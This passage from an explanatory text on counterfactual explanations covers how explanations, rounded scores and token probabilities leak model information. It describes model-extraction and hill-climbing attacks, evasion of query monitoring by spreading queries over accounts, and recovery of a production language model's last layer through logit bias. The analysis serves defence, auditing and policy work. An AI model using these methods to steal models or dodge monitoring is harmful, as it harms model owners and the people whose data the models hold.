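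Computing time is another drawback. ACE needs about 500 cleaning steps per explanation, although Jeanneret and colleagues report that it is 3.6 times faster than DiME. *FiRe* (2026) credits ACE mainly with more meaningful changes, not with less computation. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) restrict the edits to regions that matter for the decision. They report that their method is more than 30 times faster than their baseline, with similar or better quality on five datasets.

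Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the diffusion model and make it decide through named concepts, which users can switch on and off. This comes close to what Browne and Swift asked for, because it explains decisions through changes that people can name. The method suits new systems better than existing ones, because its explanations describe the built-in classifier, not one that a hospital or bank already uses.

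### Checking a single result

Someone who has one proposed counterfactual, from whatever method, can check it as follows:

1. **Submit it.** Give the model that makes the real decision the exact values that the person will read, after any rounding. Success on a filtered, retrained or imitation model isn't enough.
2. **Look for impossible values and combinations.** A grade average of 8.4 fails at once. If the result changes race or another feature that the person can't alter, fix that feature and search again for advice, but keep the first result as possible grounds for a complaint.
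3. **Try to shorten it.** Undo each change separately, then run a different search with the same distance. If the decision survives without one of the changes, leave that change out of the explanation.
4. **Look for support in real cases.** Find the closest case that correctly received the new decision, and test points between it and the result. If the decision changes on the straight line, try a route through other real cases before calling the result unjustified.
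5. **Ask whether the new decision would be right.** This takes an expert or records of later outcomes. If the decision would be wrong, send the result to the developer as a fault, even if it looks realistic.
6. **Make the change in the world when that is cheap.** A new photograph with a frown takes a minute and doesn't depend on the program that suggested it.

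## Deciding how much of a model to reveal

Checking a counterfactual requires some access to the model. Testing it takes one query, but searching for a closer counterfactual can take many. The model's owner decides what each query returns, and an answer that helps an applicant also helps someone who wants to fool or copy the model.

### Confidence values

A confidence value shows a refused customer how close she came and which change would help most. It also makes searching easier. For the bank's linear score, it cuts the number of queries needed to find the closest crossing from about 20 to three. A cautious owner might therefore round it. This is what the applicant at (1, 1) would see as she adds savings:

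| Savings added | Exact score | Score rounded down | Probability to the nearest percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.1 | −2.6 | −3 | 7% |
| 0.25 | −2 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Rounding the score to a whole number hides a step of 0.1 but not one of 0.25. Rounding the probability to a whole percent hides neither step, and she can still tell the effect of income from that of savings, because a step of 0.1 in income gives 6%. Someone with a score of −9 would learn less, because the probability would still round to 0% after adding half a unit of savings.

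Larger steps also reduce the effect of rounding. If the applicant submits a form with 100 more units of income, her rounded score rises from −3 to 297, which gives the slope to within 0.01. Three queries are still enough to locate the boundary almost exactly if the score is linear. A curved score would require shorter steps and more queries, because a long step measures only the average slope.

She can also compare tiny changes despite the rounding if she starts from a point where the rounded score is about to change. At (1, 1.24), the exact score is −2.04, which rounds down to −3. Adding 0.01 to savings raises the rounded score to −2, but adding 0.01 to income leaves it at −3.

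Adler (2004) used this idea in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*. An industry group had recommended rounding match scores to stop hill climbing. Adler's program adds noise to one quarter of a face image until the rounded score drops by one level. It then tries changes in the opposite quarter and keeps the one that raises the score most.

Adler tested the program on five faces with commercial software, using 135,000 comparisons per run. For a representative face, the estimated probability that the two pictures being compared showed the same person rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with almost no rounding, 0.997 with moderate rounding and 0.978 with the coarsest.

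Adler concluded that rounding doesn't protect stored faces from reconstruction. However, the images made under the coarsest rounding would not have passed a system that wrongly accepts 1% of strangers. An intruder could expect to get past that system with about 100 photographs of strangers anyway, so Adler's method mainly threatens the privacy of the person whose face it reconstructs.

Scores rounded to whole numbers may also reveal too much to prevent an attack. *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack on a fingerprint card that returned whole-number scores from 0 to 100. The attack broke 123 of 150 accounts in fewer rounds than random guessing would need. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) studies attacks on systems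 that return no score, only a decision to accept or reject.

### Altered answers and query monitoring

An owner can also mislead a search by altering the model's answers. In *Counter-Samples*, Bokobza and Mirsky (2024) add noise to each submitted image, then move it further into the class the model already assigns it. The model answers for this altered image, so an attacker measures slopes at a point she didn't choose.

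They tested ten attacks with up to 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the defense raised the failure rate of Square Attack from 0% to 47%, and that of HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, from 15% to 49%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.1% to 91.2%. This is a good result for such a small loss of accuracy, but about half of the attempts with these two attacks still succeeded.

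The method would suit a bank less well. A refused applicant would receive the confidence value of someone further from acceptance than she is, so she would overestimate how much she had to change.

Monitoring looks for suspicious queries without changing the model's answers. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes PRADA, which detects unusual distributions of queries from people trying to copy a model. Other systems check each user's history for a series of inputs that approach an adversarial example. Bokobza and Mirsky object that these systems scale poorly and assume an attacker uses only one account.

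Monitoring is most useful against long searches. The Boundary Attack sends a million or so similar images, which should be easy to notice, but three loan applications would not stand out. A customer asking how much more to save may also send the same queries as an attacker. For a bank, limiting the number of queries per verified customer is simpler than monitoring, and few honest applicants would reach the limit.

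### What a counterfactual gives away

A counterfactual explanation reveals a point on or near the decision boundary. If that point is the closest one to the original input by straight-line distance, it also reveals which way the boundary runs there, because the shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant at (1, 1) that it would have accepted her at (1.36, 1.48). The changes, 0.36 and 0.48, are in the ratio 3 to 4, so the boundary has the form 3x₁ + 4x₂ = constant. Putting the suggested point into the formula gives a constant of 10, so she has learned the bank's entire rule from one explanation.

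Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this works for any linear classifier with any number of features. Rounding the advice to (1.4, 1.5) would hardly help the bank, because the direction would be off by less than two degrees.

An explanation that minimizes L1 distance reveals less. Here it is (1, 1.75), which gives one point on the boundary and shows that no feature has a larger weight than savings. If a second applicant at (2, 0.5) learns that she needs savings of 1, the two applicants can combine their answers to work out the boundary line. With p features, p + 1 well-chosen explanations are enough. The bank can also recommend a point slightly past the boundary to give the applicant a safety margin. Otto and colleagues find that this margin only doubles the number of queries needed if the searcher knows its size.

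Decision trees can be just as exposed. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, ask for the closest counterfactual to the centre of a region, split the region at the value that changed, and repeat the process in each part. Suppose a bank accepts anyone with an income or savings of at least 2, and both features run from 0 to 3. This method recovers the rule exactly in five queries:

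1. The centre, (1.5, 1.5), is refused, and one of its two closest counterfactuals has an income of 2. The searcher splits the region there.
2. Among incomes of 2 or more, no counterfactual exists, so the bank accepts everyone.
3. Among lower incomes, the centre is (1, 1.5), and the closest counterfactual has savings of 2. The searcher splits this part there.
4. Among low incomes with savings below 2, no counterfactual exists, so the bank refuses everyone.
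5. Among low incomes with savings of 2 or more, no counterfactual exists, so the bank accepts everyone.

The method needs a service that finds exact counterfactuals within any region the searcher names. A bank has little reason to offer such a service, since an applicant only needs an explanation of her own case.

### Copying a neural network

A searcher can copy a neural network by training another model on the answers she receives. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) did this for three networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. Each query returned a decision and a counterfactual. After 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on about 90% or more of test cases, and after 1,000 queries they agreed on 92% to 99%.

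Their comparison with ordinary copying, which uses only decisions, is less convincing. On the income data, a copy trained on 8,059 decisions agreed with the original in 81% of cases and was 76% accurate. About 76% of the people in that dataset have the lower income, so this copy had probably learned to give everyone the same answer. The attack with counterfactuals did not do much better, reaching 84% to 86% after 1,000 queries when the attacker didn't know how the data were distributed.

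A lender would normally explain only refusals. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) shows that these explanations are enough to copy the lender's model. Earlier attacks treated each counterfactual as an ordinary accepted customer. Training tends to leave a gap between the boundary and the examples on either side, so the copy's boundary ended up too far from the counterfactuals. Dissanayake and Dutta instead train the copy to give each counterfactual an acceptance probability of at least about 50%, without pushing it higher. With 400 queries, their copies agreed with the original networks on 94% to 99% of test cases across four datasets.

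They also compared types of explanation on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. These are the results after 200 queries:

| Explanation given to refused applicants | Agreement between copy and original |
|---|---|
| Closest by straight-line distance | 96% |
| Closest by L1 distance | 96% |
| Nearest real accepted customer | 96% |
| Changes only features that people can alter | 95% |
| Designed to survive changes to the model | 95% |
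| Realistic, found with a generative model (C-CHVAE) | 82% |

Here, L1 distance loses the advantage it has for a linear model. Only the realistic counterfactuals gave much protection, probably because many of them lay well inside the accepted region. They would also require applicants to make larger changes than necessary. Showing the nearest accepted customer is the worst choice for privacy, since it reveals as much about the model as the closest counterfactual does and also discloses another person's data.

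In theory, a curved boundary is hard to copy closely when the model has many features. For a smooth boundary around a convex accepted region, Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the expected error after n queries shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d − 1)), where d is the number of features. With 21 features, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many queries. But an attacker may not need such precision. A copy that is right 95% of the time already gives the attacker gradients to search with, and she can test what she finds on the real model with a few queries.

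Copying a model can also help applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score. People who pool their explanations could estimate their chances before applying.

People in the training data face a separate risk, which is that an attacker could learn their records were used. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, the attack used the distance between a person and her counterfactual to help infer whether the model had been trained on her record. When set to wrongly flag 1% of people outside the training data, it identified about 5% of those in the HELOC training data, but on two other datasets it often did little better than guessing.

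Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works against every attack. Monitoring becomes less useful as attacks need fewer queries. Aïvodji and colleagues say that the queries in their attack look like those of ordinary users, can all be sent at once, and can be spread over many accounts.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

A bank in the EU can't solve this problem by refusing to explain its decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the refused phone contract, shows how little the credit agency had told the customer. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the phone company had refused her because of the agency's assessment.

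An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her score. The Court of Justice of the European Union preferred a short statement of how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. It held that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

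The agency had also argued that it could withhold further information to protect trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. EU law therefore doesn't allow Austria's general rule that denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

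This leaves a bank some room to limit what it reveals. The right concerns a decision about a real person, so it doesn't appear to require a service that explains unlimited hypothetical applications. The judgment also doesn't require the smallest possible variation or specify which distance to use. For the bank's linear model, "you needed savings of 1.75" is easier to understand than the mixed change and reveals less of the rule.

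However, the bank shouldn't protect itself by exaggerating how much the applicant needs to save. It could truthfully tell her that savings of 4 would have been enough, but she could then spend years saving money she didn't need. If the rule relies on things that make people more likely to repay, the bank loses little when applicants learn it. The bank has more to lose if people can satisfy the rule by reporting two extra pets, and fixing the rule is the better remedy for that.

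### Token probabilities

Language models raise a similar question about confidence values. At each step, a model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities help developers judge how sure the model is, but they can also reveal part of the model itself.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Their attack works because the last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary. If there are 2,048 internal numbers, every list of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 basic lists. An attacker who collects more than 2,048 lists of scores can work out how many internal numbers there are and recover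 the layer, apart from a change of coordinates.

The interface returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time. It also let users add a bias to any token's score, so the attackers could raise each token in turn until its probability was reported. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. One defence is to stop users from combining a bias with reported probabilities.

Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop the attack if users can still set a bias. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the smallest bias that works shows how far the token's score was below the top score. She can find this amount by bisection, as the applicant did with her income. An owner should therefore consider what users can control as well as what they can see.

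### Access for auditors

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than query a model. With access to its weights and gradients, auditors can run stronger attacks, study how it works internally and test how further training changes it. They also need documents about how the developer built and tested the model.

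The case for fuller access is strongest with a model like the bank's, because an auditor who has the parameters can often use an exact solver to prove that no closer crossing exists. Exact solvers don't work on the largest language models, so fuller access to those models gives auditors better tests but not proof. Auditors should also run searches that use only queries, because masked gradients can mislead a search that relies on gradients.

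Developers reasonably object that extra copies of the weights increase the risk of theft, that auditors may learn commercial secrets, and that supervised access takes staff time and computing power. Casper and colleagues answer that contracts can protect secrets and that auditors can work on the developer's premises or run their tests through a secure interface, neither of which requires the weights to leave the company.

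An interface that hides the weights but returns gradients still needs strict controls. One study that Oksuz and colleagues review found that a single gradient query reveals all the weights of a linear model. It also found that a copy of a small digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when the interface returned only labels. Giving gradients to a named auditor under contract is acceptable, but giving them to the general public is unwise.

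Rules are moving towards fuller access. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to give evaluation teams adequate access, which may include gradients and raw scores, while keeping the model secure. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

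Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had. This would burden developers very little and make audits much easier to interpret. "We found no closer crossing" is weak evidence if the auditors made 1,000 queries that returned only decisions, but it can be a proof if they had the parameters and ran an exact solver to completion.
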